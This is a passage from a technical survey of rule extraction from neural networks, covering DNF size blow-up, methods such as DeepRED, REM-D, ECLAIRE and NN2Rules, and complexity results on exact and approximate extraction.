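Step 5 cannot remove any of the 80,000 conjunctions. When only the nine inputs in one conjunction are on, three hidden units are on, each with the minimum number of inputs it needs, and the output has the minimum number of hidden units it needs. Turning off any of the nine inputs therefore turns the output off, so a conjunction that covers this case must require all nine. It then cannot cover any of the other 79,999 cases of this kind, because each has a different set of nine inputs on. Every equivalent DNF therefore has at least 80,000 conjunctions. Listing the rules for "no" and treating "yes" as the default helps little, because that still takes 10 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 33,750 rules.

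The total number of conjunctions can be smaller when hidden units share inputs. In the extreme case, all five units read the same six inputs, and the whole network reduces to "at least 3 of 6", which has 20 conjunctions. But a program that expands every rule before deleting redundant conjunctions still has to generate all 80,000.

The alternative is to stop after step 2 and keep the hidden units as named conditions. The output then needs 10 conjunctive rules and each of the five hidden units needs 20, for a total of 110. With M-of-N rules, six are enough. The difference in the number of rules grows with depth, as the table's last column shows for a network in which each of the 30 inputs is itself a unit that is on when at least 3 of its own 6 inputs are on.

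| Form of the rules | One hidden layer, 30 inputs | Two hidden layers, 180 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat DNF | 80,000 | about 4 × 10^16 |
| Conjunctive rules with named hidden units | 110 | 710 |
| M-of-N rules with named hidden units | 6 | 36 |

### Keeping the names of hidden units

Six rules are easy to apply, but a reader may still not understand them. To understand "Yes if at least 3 of {h1, h2, h3, h4, h5}", the reader must know what h1 to h5 stand for. In a network for credit decisions, h4 might be on when at least three of six unrelated facts about an applicant are true, and no ordinary word describes that. Towell and Shavlik could call a unit "minus35" because their networks began as rules about DNA, but the hidden units of most networks have no such names. Contradictions can also be hard to see in rules that refer to hidden units by name. In the small network above, a reader can't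 tell from "g and not k" that one way of turning g on rules out one way of turning k off.

Zilke considered using brackets in the final rules to keep the intermediate structure visible, which might reveal useful features that a network had formed. Zilke left the idea for later work, partly because the rules would probably be longer, since deleting every redundant condition would lose information about the hidden units.

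Naming the intermediate conditions is sometimes worthwhile. One of Zilke's test networks computes parity, which means it outputs yes when an odd number of its eight inputs are on. A flat DNF for this function needs 128 conjunctions of eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. The network, however, first compares neighbouring inputs in pairs and then compares the results. Seven named conditions describe it completely, each with the plain meaning "exactly one of these two holds". Each takes two conjunctions of two conditions, so the whole description has 14 rules and 28 conditions.

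The xDNN(ASP) system of Trieu and Son keeps the names. It writes the network as an answer set program, a kind of logic program in which rules can use one another's conclusions. For their small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, the six rules amount to this:

- The answer is 0 if A holds, and 1 if "not A" holds.
- A holds if B does. A also holds if C does.
- B holds if both inputs are off. C holds if both are on.

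A stands for "the second-layer unit is at most −0.37", B for "a particular first-layer unit is at most 0.22", and C for "that same first-layer unit is above 0.75". The program never has to expand a negation, because "not A" means that no rule leads to A. But if extraction misses one of the ways to reach A, the program treats A as false for those inputs and gives the wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty.

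### Replacing one condition at a time

DeepRED, which Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, extends CRED, the decision-tree method for networks with one hidden layer, to any number of hidden layers. For each possible answer, it starts as CRED does, with a decision tree on the last hidden layer's activations. It then grows another tree for each condition in the first one, such as "unit 4 is above 0.3". CRED predicts these conditions from the inputs, but DeepRED predicts them from the previous hidden layer, and repeats this layer by layer until the conditions refer to the inputs. Finally, it merges the rules one layer at a time, starting at the output and cleaning up after each merger, to get rules that predict the output from the inputs.

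The clean-up deletes rules that can never hold, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. It also shortens rules with redundant conditions, so "above 0.4 and above 0.5" becomes "above 0.5". Units that no rule mentions drop out automatically.

Merging is where the growth happens. If a rule has three conditions and the trees for them give 20 rules each, the merged layer has 8,000 rules in place of that one. Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED on five networks with various settings, allowing each run 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours:

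| Network | Units in each hidden layer | Runs | Completed | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10, 5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Letters | 40, 30 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial data, first set | 10, 5 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial data, second set | 10, 5 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Parity of eight inputs | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

About 46% of the runs failed, and Zilke traces every memory failure to the merging stage. Depth alone evidently doesn't cause the failures, since the parity network, which is the deepest, had none, while networks with only 15 hidden units often failed. The parity network was built by hand from simple parts, so each of its conditions needs only a few rules, whereas trained units tend to need many.

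Some completed runs produced rule sets too large to be useful. One run on the digits produced 275,104 rules, and the program could not finish calculating their fidelity within the 24 hours. Another run reached 94% fidelity with 120,426 conditions. A single decision tree trained on the network's answers, without using any hidden units, also reached about 94% with eight conditions.

On parity, however, DeepRED, given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, while the single tree never did better than chance on unseen inputs. DeepRED does better because it uses the hidden units. To describe a unit that compares two inputs, it needs only the four combinations of those two inputs, regardless of the values of the others. For parity over four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough, because they include all four combinations at each comparison.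 A tree built only from inputs and outputs would need all sixteen.

REM-D, presented in *REM* by Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, refines DeepRED for health care data. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) reports that REM-D grows its trees with C5.0, which is faster than the C4.5 program in DeepRED, and that it saves memory by substituting each set of rules as soon as it has extracted them. REM-D still replaces one condition at a time, so the running time of both methods grows exponentially with the depth of the network and with the number of training examples.

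Long chains of trees also accumulate errors. Each tree only approximates the condition it describes, and the next tree down only approximates the conditions that the first tree uses. In a network with five hidden layers, a final rule depends on six successive trees.

### Replacing a whole rule at once

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to avoid both the multiplication and the long chains. It treats each hidden layer separately:

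1. Grow a tree that predicts the network's answer from this layer's activations, and turn it into rules.
2. Take one of these rules and label every training example according to whether all the rule's conditions hold together.
3. Grow a second tree that predicts this label directly from the inputs.
4. Each path that ends in "yes" becomes a rule for the answer that the original rule gave.

ECLAIRE puts the rules from all the layers into one set and decides the output by a vote among them. If no rule applies to a case, it gives a default answer. For a rule with two conditions, DeepRED grows a decision tree for each condition and combines every rule from one tree with every rule from the other, so 10 rules for one condition and 12 for the other become 120 combined rules. ECLAIRE avoids this multiplication by growing a single tree for both conditions.

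The bound on the running time follows from a simple fact about trees: one that learns from N examples has at most N leaves. Each layer therefore gives at most N rules, and each rule requires one more tree. Growing a tree with C5.0 takes time proportional to N²m, where m is the largest number of units in any layer. For d hidden layers, the total is proportional to

d × N × N²m = dN³m

The time grows only in proportion to the network's depth and width, although doubling the number of training examples can multiply it by eight.

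ECLAIRE is fast because it only looks for rules that fit the training examples. An exact set of rules for the output would still need the 80,000 conjunctions. In the "3 of 5" example, one of ECLAIRE's first-stage rules might be "h1 and h2 and h3", which takes 8,000 conjunctions to describe exactly. With 1,000 training examples, the second tree has at most 1,000 leaves, so it can only approximate that rule.

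Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the three methods on six data sets, using a version of DeepRED with C5.0. They included a single C5.0 tree trained on the network's answers. Each cell gives the average fidelity, number of rules and running time in seconds:

| Data set | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial "exactly one of two" | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 | 88.2%; 3,337; 116 | 91.4%; 87; 4 | 53.0%; 1; 0.2 |
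| Breast cancer, receptor type | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 | 92.3%; 1,573; 155 | 94.7%; 48; 61 | 93.0%; 22; 21 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%; 599; 523 | 89.4%; 71; 129 | 89.4%; 30; 54 | 89.3%; 13; 17 |
| MAGIC (telescope readings) | 81.0%; 5,143; 708 | 81.1%; 3,617; 356 | 87.4%; 396; 58 | 85.4%; 58; 3 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 | 87.3%; 1,183; 2,981 | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 | 94.1%; 151; 87 |
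| Letters, 26 classes | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 | 4.0%; 13,144; 1,577 | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 | 60.3%; 468; 5 |

ECLAIRE clearly beats DeepRED and REM-D, although the comparison is somewhat lopsided on the larger data sets, where the two older methods could finish within the six-hour limit only with very coarse trees. On the letter data, for instance, a tree could not split a group containing less than 30% of the examples, which makes it almost impossible to tell 26 letters apart. Their low fidelity results from the growth in rules, since finer trees would have produced more rules than the program could handle.

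The single tree matches or beats DeepRED and REM-D on nearly every task except the artificial one. ECLAIRE has higher fidelity than the tree on four of the five real data sets, but only by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, and it needs two to ten times as many rules. It does worse than the tree on the letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, too few examples satisfy each intermediate rule for the second tree to learn from. Adding the original inputs as one more layer raised the fidelity to 64.7%, with 1,842 rules.

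The best argument for looking at hidden units is the artificial task from Trieu and Son's first larger test, in which only two of the ten features matter. The single tree found nothing. ECLAIRE's rules rarely tested the other eight features, but DeepRED's and REM-D's often did. *CGXplain* describes this as a general problem with decompositional methods, since nothing guarantees that the rules use the same variables as the network. Even so, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules for a task that two short rules for "yes" would describe.

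The number of rules also varied between training runs on this task, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 for DeepRED, 6,300 for REM-D and 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the large variation to small changes in the data, which can change the size of a tree, and to the multiplication of several such trees, which magnifies the differences. ECLAIRE is not always stable, though. When Trieu and Son tried it on the same task with networks that had one hidden layer, its accuracy for one of them ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across five splits of the data. A network with one hidden layer gives ECLAIRE only one set of rules to vote, which may explain some of the difference.

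ECLAIRE is faster, but its rules explain less. They link the inputs directly to the output, so they no longer show how one layer builds on another. The voting also makes each rule less informative, because a reader who finds a rule that fits a case still has to check whether other rules outvote it.

### Carrying linear functions forward

All three methods learn their rules from training examples, whereas *NN2Rules* works from the weights alone. Its rules match the network on every possible input, provided that the hidden units are ReLUs and the inputs are categorical. It gives each unit a list of pairs. Each pair has a condition on the inputs and a linear function that gives the unit's exact output whenever the condition holds, so the output isn't rounded to on or off.

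The paper's example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Its two hidden units are

n1 = ReLU(4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big − 5)

n2 = ReLU(3 red + 2 yellow + 2 small + 3 medium + 3 big − 5)

and the answer is "ripe" when n1 + n2 − 1 is above zero. Each name stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. If the tomato is red, both units output "medium + big", so the sum is 2(medium + big) − 1, which is above zero unless the tomato is small. If it is yellow, both units output 0 and the sum is −1. The network's rule is therefore "red, and medium or big".

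If each of p hidden units has a list of n conditions, combining the lists could require checking n^p combinations. *NN2Rules* avoids this by putting the features in a fixed order and requiring every condition to start with the first feature and skip none. Two conditions are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. For example, "red" and "red, small" combine into "red, small", while "yellow" and "red, small" contradict each other. A program can sort the lists alphabetically and merge them in pairs, using a single pass for each merge, in total time proportional to pn log(pn).

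However, the lists can get very long, because a rule that cannot skip features has to include values that make no difference. For the "3 of 5" example, with the inputs ordered by hidden unit, an ordered list needs about 105 million rules for "yes", compared with 80,000 in the flat DNF. *NN2Rules* acknowledges that the fixed order breaks rules into fragments.

The tests used networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The full lists have a fidelity of 100% by design. The shorter lists keep only the rules that apply to at least one training case:

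| Data set | Rules, full list | Rules, shorter list | Fidelity, shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car evaluation | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The last column covers only test cases that the network got wrong, which are often the ones people most want explained. For cars, leaving out just 19 rules that no training case needed reduced fidelity on these mistakes to 53.8%. Rare rules that seem unnecessary may therefore be needed to find a network's faults.

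*NN2Rules* also accepts networks with sigmoid hidden units, but only by treating each unit as binary. The guarantee of 100% then applies to the binary approximation, so the approximation's two errors on the four-input example network would remain.

### Capping the length of conjunctions

Liu and colleagues extended their recursive algorithm to whole networks by describing every unit in the first hidden layer, using those descriptions to express the second layer in terms of the inputs, and continuing until they reached the output. To keep the rules short, they limited each conjunction to three conditions. They trained sigmoid networks with three different architectures until the training loss fell below 0.02, and then treated the units as threshold units.

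All three architectures gave the same rules on each data set. In an artificial test based on a rule from cell biology, with five relevant inputs and ten irrelevant ones, the method recovered the correct rule every time. For 232 voting records from the US Congress, its rule classed a member as a Democrat if they voted against freezing physicians' fees, or if they voted for the budget resolution, against the ban on anti-satellite tests, and for cutting back the synthetic fuels corporation. This rule was correct for 98.3% of the records. For 5,644 mushrooms, the rule was "edible if the spore print is not green and the odour is none, almond or anise", which was correct for 99.7%. C4.5 found the same rule without the spore print condition, and was correct for 98.7%.

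These figures compare the rules with the correct answers on the data used to train the networks. They don't measure fidelity or performance on new cases.

The short mushroom rule also depended on when training stopped. Liu and colleagues trained one of the architectures further, now with mean squared error as the loss. They got the same rule at a loss of 0.0228, even with a cap of six conditions, and again at 0.00258. At 0.00086, the rule had more than 20 conditions in total, although each conjunction still had at most three. They suspect overfitting, but the network had probably learned many of the exceptions to the short rule by then, and a faithful description has to include them. The short rule is wrong about roughly 17 mushrooms, while a loss of 0.00086 over 5,644 mushrooms is equivalent to only about five complete errors.

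A cap on length can discard real parts of a rule without any warning. Liu and colleagues illustrate their cap with this unit:

5x1 + 3x2 + 3x3 + 2x4 + 2x5 ≥ 10

With at most three conditions per conjunction, the result is

x1 and ((x2 and (x3 or x4 or x5)) or (x3 and (x4 or x5)))

The unit can be on without x1, because x2, x3, x4 and x5 together contribute exactly 10, which is enough to turn it on. The cap on the number of conditions excludes this conjunction, which has four. The resulting rule is wrong on only one of the 32 input combinations, but it would lead a reader to conclude that the unit can never be on without x1.

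In a network, the effect of a cap on conditions depends on where it applies. In the "3 of 5" example, a cap of three on each unit's own rule loses nothing, because no unit needs more. The same cap on the final rules removes all 80,000 conjunctions, because each has nine conditions. The extracted rule then never outputs yes, although the network outputs yes on 77% of its possible inputs.

A rule for a single hidden unit can be wrong only by giving "off" when the unit is on. Substituting that rule into the output rule can reverse the error. If the output rule contains "not h" and the cap has removed one of the ways to turn h on, "not h" can evaluate to true while h is on, and the extracted rule can then output true when the network's output is false.

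## What combination costs with binary and with smooth units

Capping the length of conjunctions keeps rules short but can make them wrong. Other ways of combining unit descriptions involve similar trade-offs among the time needed to find the rules, the length of the rules, and the error from replacing smooth activations with fixed values. A network can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another. The 30-input network that needs 80,000 conjunctions is easy to describe unit by unit, so the difficulty is almost entirely the length of its rules. For other networks the whole rule is "never", but establishing that may take an astronomically long search. Threshold units involve no rounding, so search time and rule length can be studied in them without that error.

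### Why finding the rules is hard

The simplest question about a network is whether any input makes it output yes. An exact DNF makes this easy to answer, because every conjunction that doesn't contradict itself describes such an input. A fast method for extracting exact DNFs would therefore give a fast way to answer the question. Liu and colleagues proved that the question is NP-hard, even for networks with only two hidden units.

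NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard: given some positive whole numbers and a target, does any selection of the numbers add up to exactly the target? Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 9 and the target 12. The network has one on/off input for each number, and both hidden units compute the same sum:

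3x1 + 5x2 + 6x3 + 9x4

Hidden unit y1 is on when the sum is at least 12, and y2 is on when it is at least 13. The output is on when y1 − y2 is at least 1, which requires y1 on and y2 off, so the sum must be exactly 12. Only 3 + 9 adds up to 12, so the network's rule is "x1 and x4 and not x2 and not x3". With a target of 13, no selection adds up to the target, so the rule is "never".

Four numbers have only 16 possible selections, but a hundred have about 10^30. Showing that none of them works is also different from finding one that does, because no single input can prove it. For networks of threshold units, showing that the output is never yes is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that either. The shortest possible rule, that the output is never yes, can therefore be one of the hardest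 to find.

The subset-sum proof needs very large weights. Liu and colleagues also give a proof that uses only weights of −1, 0 and 1, but many hidden units. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of at most three conditions. Each clause becomes a hidden unit. For example, the unit for "a or not b or c" is on when a − b + c is at least 0, which fails only when b is on and the other two are off. The output is on when every hidden unit is on, so it can be on only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

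Sigmoid units do not make the problem easier. Adding 0.5 to each clause unit's net input and multiplying the result by 16 before applying the sigmoid puts every activation within 0.0004 of 0 or 1. With 1,000 clauses, the errors add up to at most 0.34, so a threshold of 999.5 at the output unit still separates 1,000 satisfied clauses from 999.

Golea (1996) wrote an early technical report on the subject, *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. Two years later, *Truth will come to light*, a survey by Tickle, Andrews, Golea and colleagues (1998), still listed a consistent theoretical basis among the field's needs.

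### Calculating probabilities instead of rules

The two proofs need either very large weights or many hidden units. For networks with neither, Liu and colleagues give a method that calculates the probability that the output is yes, assuming each input is independently on with a known probability. The output can be yes exactly when this probability is above zero.

For a single unit with positive weights, let T(i, s) be the probability that the inputs from number i onwards contribute at least s. Input i is either on, which leaves s − wi for the others to contribute, or off, which leaves s:

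T(i, s) = pi × T(i+1, s − wi) + (1 − pi) × T(i+1, s)

Here pᵢ is the probability that input i is on. For example, suppose a unit is on when 3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 4, and each input is on half the time. If a is on, the other inputs must contribute at least 1, which happens with probability 7/8. If a is off, they must contribute at least 4, which happens with probability 1/4. The probability that the unit is on is the average of these, 9/16.

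The method is a dynamic program. It calculates each T(i, s) once and stores it, which saves work because many input combinations leave the same amount for the remaining inputs to contribute. For n inputs and a threshold of θ, the table has at most nθ entries. The running time therefore depends on the size of the threshold, and adding three digits to every number makes the table 1,000 times as large. This dependence is probably unavoidable, even for one unit. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, if the weights can be arbitrarily large, counting the inputs that turn on a single threshold unit is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

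For a network, the program keeps track of how much each hidden unit still needs. With n inputs and h units in a single hidden layer, with thresholds Γ1 to Γh, the time is proportional to

n × Γ1 × Γ2 × … × Γh + 3^h

Each additional hidden unit multiplies the first term by its threshold, so the method suits only networks with very few hidden units. If the network has more than one hidden layer, the program must also run all 2^h on/off patterns of the first hidden layer through the rest of the network.

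Liu and colleagues tested the method on sigmoid networks with ten inputs and two hidden units. Each network had been trained on one of three known functions, such as "at least 5 of 10". They treated the sigmoid units as threshold units, rounded the rescaled weights to whole numbers, and calculated five probabilities for each network, such as the probability of a yes when x1 is on. Fourteen of the fifteen probabilities matched those of the functions. The other was 0.883 instead of 0.893, a difference of five inputs in 512. Treating the units as binary probably did not cause this error, because random sampling from the sigmoid network itself gave an average of 0.880, with a standard error of about 0.003. The network had most likely learned the function slightly wrong. Matching probabilities are weaker evidence than high fidelity, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

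The test networks were also too small to need the method. With two thresholds of 150, the table has 10 × 150 × 150 = 225,000 entries. Ten inputs have only 1,024 combinations, and a program could run all of them through the network. With 30 inputs, the table has 675,000 entries, but there are over a billion combinations.

The method's advantage over sampling is clearest for rare answers. For a hand-built network that outputs yes only when all 20 of its inputs are on, the program found the exact probability of a yes, about one in a million. Ten thousand random samples produced no yes.

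On real data, a person writes the rules by hand, using the probabilities as a guide. Liu and colleagues picked high-ranking conditions for 3,196 chess endgames and combined three of them into a rule that was right on 90.4% of the endgames. They acknowledge that inputs in real data are rarely independent, so the probabilities describe a population that may be quite different from the real one.

### How levels multiply

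Ten hidden units have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of states if each unit is either on or off, 59,049 if each has three levels, and 9,765,625 if each has five. The NeuroRule system calculates the network's output for every combination, which was easy for the 18 combinations in its pruned network but would be slow for millions.

Many combinations can never occur. With 12 on/off inputs, for instance, at most 4,096 of the 59,049 combinations are possible, because each input case produces only one. But working out which ones are possible can be just as hard as the original problem. In the subset-sum network, deciding whether the combination of hidden states "y1 on and y2 off" can occur is the subset-sum problem itself. A method can skip this check and write rules for impossible combinations too. These rules never fire, so they don't reduce fidelity, but they make the list longer.

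The number of different activations a smooth unit can have depends on its weights. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of inputs gives a different sum, so a unit with n on/off inputs has 2^n different activations. For 20 inputs that is 1,048,576, whereas 20 equal weights give only 21. If the weights are whole numbers between −W and W, there are at most 2nW + 1 different sums, which is 401 for 20 inputs and W = 10. Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, so describing a unit with a small set of activation levels is nearly always an approximation.

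Thrun's validity interval analysis avoids the list of combinations by passing ranges of activations through the network instead of fixed levels.

### How much rounding can change

Suppose that hidden unit j has activation hj and output weight vj, and that a method replaces hj with a level that differs from it by at most ej. The output's net input is a weighted sum, so this replacement moves it by at most |vj| × ej. For all the hidden units together, it moves by at most

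|v1| × e1 + |v2| × e2 + … + |vh| × eh

If the net input is further from zero than this, its sign cannot change, so the answer stays the same. The net input's distance from zero is called the answer's margin.

In the four-input example network, both output weights are 4. On (1,1,0,0), the binary reading replaces activations of 0.73 and 0.05 with 1 and 0. This can shift the output unit's net input by at most 4 × 0.27 + 4 × 0.05, which is 1.27 when computed from the unrounded activations. The real net input is −0.39, and its distance from zero is well short of the bound, so the bound can't guarantee that the binary reading gives the same answer. The two errors partly cancel, so the actual shift is 0.89, which is still enough to change the answer from no to yes. The table applies the same calculation to every input.

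| On in each pair | Number of inputs | Largest possible shift | Margin | Guaranteed? | Answer after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 3.12 | yes | same |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 1.27 | 2.23 | yes | same |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2.15 | 1.35 | no | same |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.27 | 0.39 | no | **changes** |
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 2.15 | 0.50 | no | same |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 2.15 | 2.35 | yes | same |

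The bound guarantees six of the sixteen answers. Of the other ten, only two change, so a missing guarantee is a reason to check an answer but doesn't show that it is wrong. On (1,1,1,0), for instance, one activation rises by 0.27 and the other falls by 0.27, and the net input doesn't change.

The bound also shows how the number of combinations grows as the permitted error shrinks. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into k equal parts and using their midpoints as levels puts every activation within 1/(2k) of its level. The net input then moves by at most V/(2k), where V is the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. In the example, V is 8 and the smallest margin is 0.39, so 11 levels per unit guarantee that no answer changes. For ten hidden units with output weights of 4, V is 40, and the same margin requires 52 levels per unit, or about 1.4 × 10^17 combinations. Halving the permitted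 error doubles the number of levels per unit, which multiplies the number of combinations by 1,024.

Fitting the levels to the actual activations can greatly reduce the number needed, and in the example three per unit are enough. When nothing more is known about the activations, a guarantee requires evenly spaced levels.

In deeper networks, errors can grow from layer to layer. The slope of a logistic sigmoid is at most 1/4, so if a unit has ten incoming weights of 4 and each incoming activation is off by 0.01, its activation can be off by ¼ × 10 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.1. After another such layer, the error can reach 1, the unit's entire range. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general version of this bound, in which each layer multiplies the possible change by the steepest slope, the number of connections and the largest weight. Real errors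 usually grow more slowly, because units on the flat parts of their curves shrink incoming errors.

### Replacing a sigmoid with a staircase

Levels also make it possible to convert a smooth network into a binary one. In the four-input network,

h1 = 0.047 + 0.222 × (x1 or x2) + 0.462 × (x1 and x2)

where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A threshold unit can compute each bracket, and h2 has the same form. The output's net input then becomes

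0.886 × [(x1 or x2) + (x3 or x4)] + 1.848 × [(x1 and x2) + (x3 and x4)] − 3.12

The conversion increases the hidden layer from two sigmoid units to four threshold units, but the new network's net input matches the original's on all sixteen inputs. The methods for binary units can now extract "at least 3 of 4" without rounding.

The same construction works approximately for any sigmoid unit, with one threshold unit for each step of the staircase. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* credits Maass, Schnitger and Sontag with the general result. It applies to networks with on/off inputs whose weights are at most W and whose output activation for a yes exceeds that for a no by at least ε. If such a network has size s and depth d, where depth counts the layers of hidden and output units, a threshold network of the same depth can compute the same function with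 a size of about

(W × s)^d / ε

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is polynomial for a fixed depth, provided that W does not grow too fast and ε does not shrink too fast. But polynomial does not mean small. With W = 10, s = 100, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives ten billion.

Converting a threshold network into a sigmoid network takes far fewer resources. The number of units and layers stays the same, and it is enough to scale up the weights and shift the biases slightly, as in the network with 1,000 clauses.

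If the weights are bounded and the margin is clear, smoothness alone cannot turn a polynomial-size description in terms of threshold units into an exponential one. The rules for the output may still be long or hard to find, because the threshold network still has to go through the hard combination step.

### Parity with few connections

Smooth units can nevertheless store much more information per connection. Parity, which is yes when an odd number of inputs are on, is the clearest example. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* describes a sigmoid network of depth 3 that computes it with a number of connections proportional to n:

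1. The first hidden layer has a single unit, sigmoid((x1 + … + xn)/n), whose activation reveals how many inputs are on.
2. The second hidden layer has a unit for each number k from 1 to n. It reads only that activation, and it switches on if the activation is high enough for at least k inputs to be on.
3. The output unit adds the activations for odd k and subtracts those for even k. The result is close to 1 for an odd count and close to 0 for an even one.

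Each step needs n connections, so the total is 3n. In threshold networks of any fixed depth, the number of connections needed for parity grows faster than n. The advantage comes from the extra layer, because at depth 2 both kinds of network need roughly n² connections.

With eight inputs, the first hidden unit's activation takes nine values between 0.50 and 0.73, rising with the number of inputs that are on. Some of these values are only 0.025 apart, and the second layer needs weights of about 421 to distinguish them. If the first unit were read as binary with a cut at 0.5, it would be "on" for every input pattern, and the rules for the output would always give the same answer. Three levels would still merge odd counts with even ones. Nine levels give a perfect and quite readable description, in which the first unit represents the number of inputs that are on.

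However, the DNF for parity is enormous whatever network computes it. Changing any one input changes the answer, so each conjunction must include all n inputs and covers only one case. The answer is yes in half of the 2^n cases, so the DNF needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions. For 100 inputs, the network has 300 connections and the DNF has about 6 × 10^29 conjunctions. No extraction method can avoid this, because the function itself determines the minimum length.

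### Networks without a clear margin

Nobody knows whether a threshold network of polynomial size can always match a network whose margins can be arbitrarily small and whose weights can be arbitrarily large. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* notes that even arbitrary logic circuits of polynomial size might not be enough. An exception is a network with one hidden layer and small whole-number weights, such as the four-input network. Each hidden unit has few possible activations, so a staircase can reproduce it exactly, whatever the margin.

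Computers store numbers with limited precision, so extremely small margins have little practical meaning for on/off inputs. With continuous inputs, however, a smooth network that outputs yes for some inputs and no for others has a boundary where the margin is zero. Even slight rounding can change the output close to that boundary.

### Exact trees for ReLU networks

ReLU networks need no rounding, even with continuous inputs. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* converts such a network into an exact decision tree that tests each hidden unit in turn. A unit outputs zero if its net input is zero or less, and otherwise outputs the net input itself, which is a weighted sum. At the end of each path, the network's output is therefore a single weighted sum of the inputs.

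For example, a network for "exactly one of two inputs" can have the hidden units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) and add them up. Two tests give four paths:

| x1 − x2 above 0? | x2 − x1 above 0? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x1 − x2 |
| no | yes | x2 − x1 |
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | impossible |

The method deletes the last path because its conditions contradict each other. The remaining three paths reproduce the network exactly for all real values of x1 and x2.

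A sigmoid network with continuous inputs generally has no finite tree of this kind, because the sigmoid curve has no straight pieces. With on/off inputs, every network has an exact tree, since a tree can test all the inputs one by one, but that can take 2^n paths for n inputs.

The ReLU tree is finite but can be huge. N hidden units give up to 2^N paths before the method deletes the contradictory ones, which is about a million for 20 units and 10^30 for 100. The same work therefore offers an eclectic alternative, Extended C-Net, which learns a decision tree from the last hidden layer's activations on data, then uses the weights to express the tree's tests in terms of the inputs. Its trees were the most compact in the comparison, but the exact conversion preserved fidelity better.

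Exactness doesn't make questions about the network easy to answer either. For one unit, we can test whether some conditions guarantee a yes by checking a single worst case, because each input either helps or hurts. In a network, an input can help through one hidden unit and hurt through another, so its least favourable value depends on the other inputs. Barceló and colleagues proved that testing such a guarantee takes polynomial time for a single unit but is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking extracted rules in general is also co-NP-hard for these networks, according to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025).

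### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method works for every network, unless every problem in NP has one. It doesn't determine how hard a particular trained network is. People don't train networks to encode subset-sum problems with thirty-digit numbers, and pruning can leave so few inputs that a program can try every combination. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their worst-case analysis and suggest looking for properties of models that better predict difficulty in practice. Similarly, training may not find a compact parity network even though one exists.

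Extracting rules from ordinary networks can still take a lot of computing resources, as DeepRED's failures on small classifiers showed. But those failures came from how DeepRED multiplies rules, so they don't show how hard exact extraction would have been for the same networks.

The NP-hardness proofs of Liu and colleagues do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the hypothesis were false, running-time bounds that assume it would no longer be proven, but the NP-hardness proofs would still hold. 3-SAT could have a method that is faster than exponential but still not polynomial. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential function, but for n = 10,000 it is already 2^100. The lengths of DNFs don't depend on the hypothesis either, because they follow from counting alone.

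### Questions that stay hard after extraction

An exact DNF does not make every question about the network easy. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, studied nine questions that someone might ask about a classifier with on/off features. Some concern a single case, such as which features are enough to produce its answer, or what smallest change would reverse it. Others concern the whole classifier:

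- How many inputs get a yes?
- Does every yes require a certain feature?
- Does a certain feature make any difference?
- Can turning a feature on ever change a yes to a no?

All nine have efficient methods for decision trees but are NP-hard for DNFs and for networks of threshold units. By this measure, converting such a network into a DNF has no benefit in the worst case.

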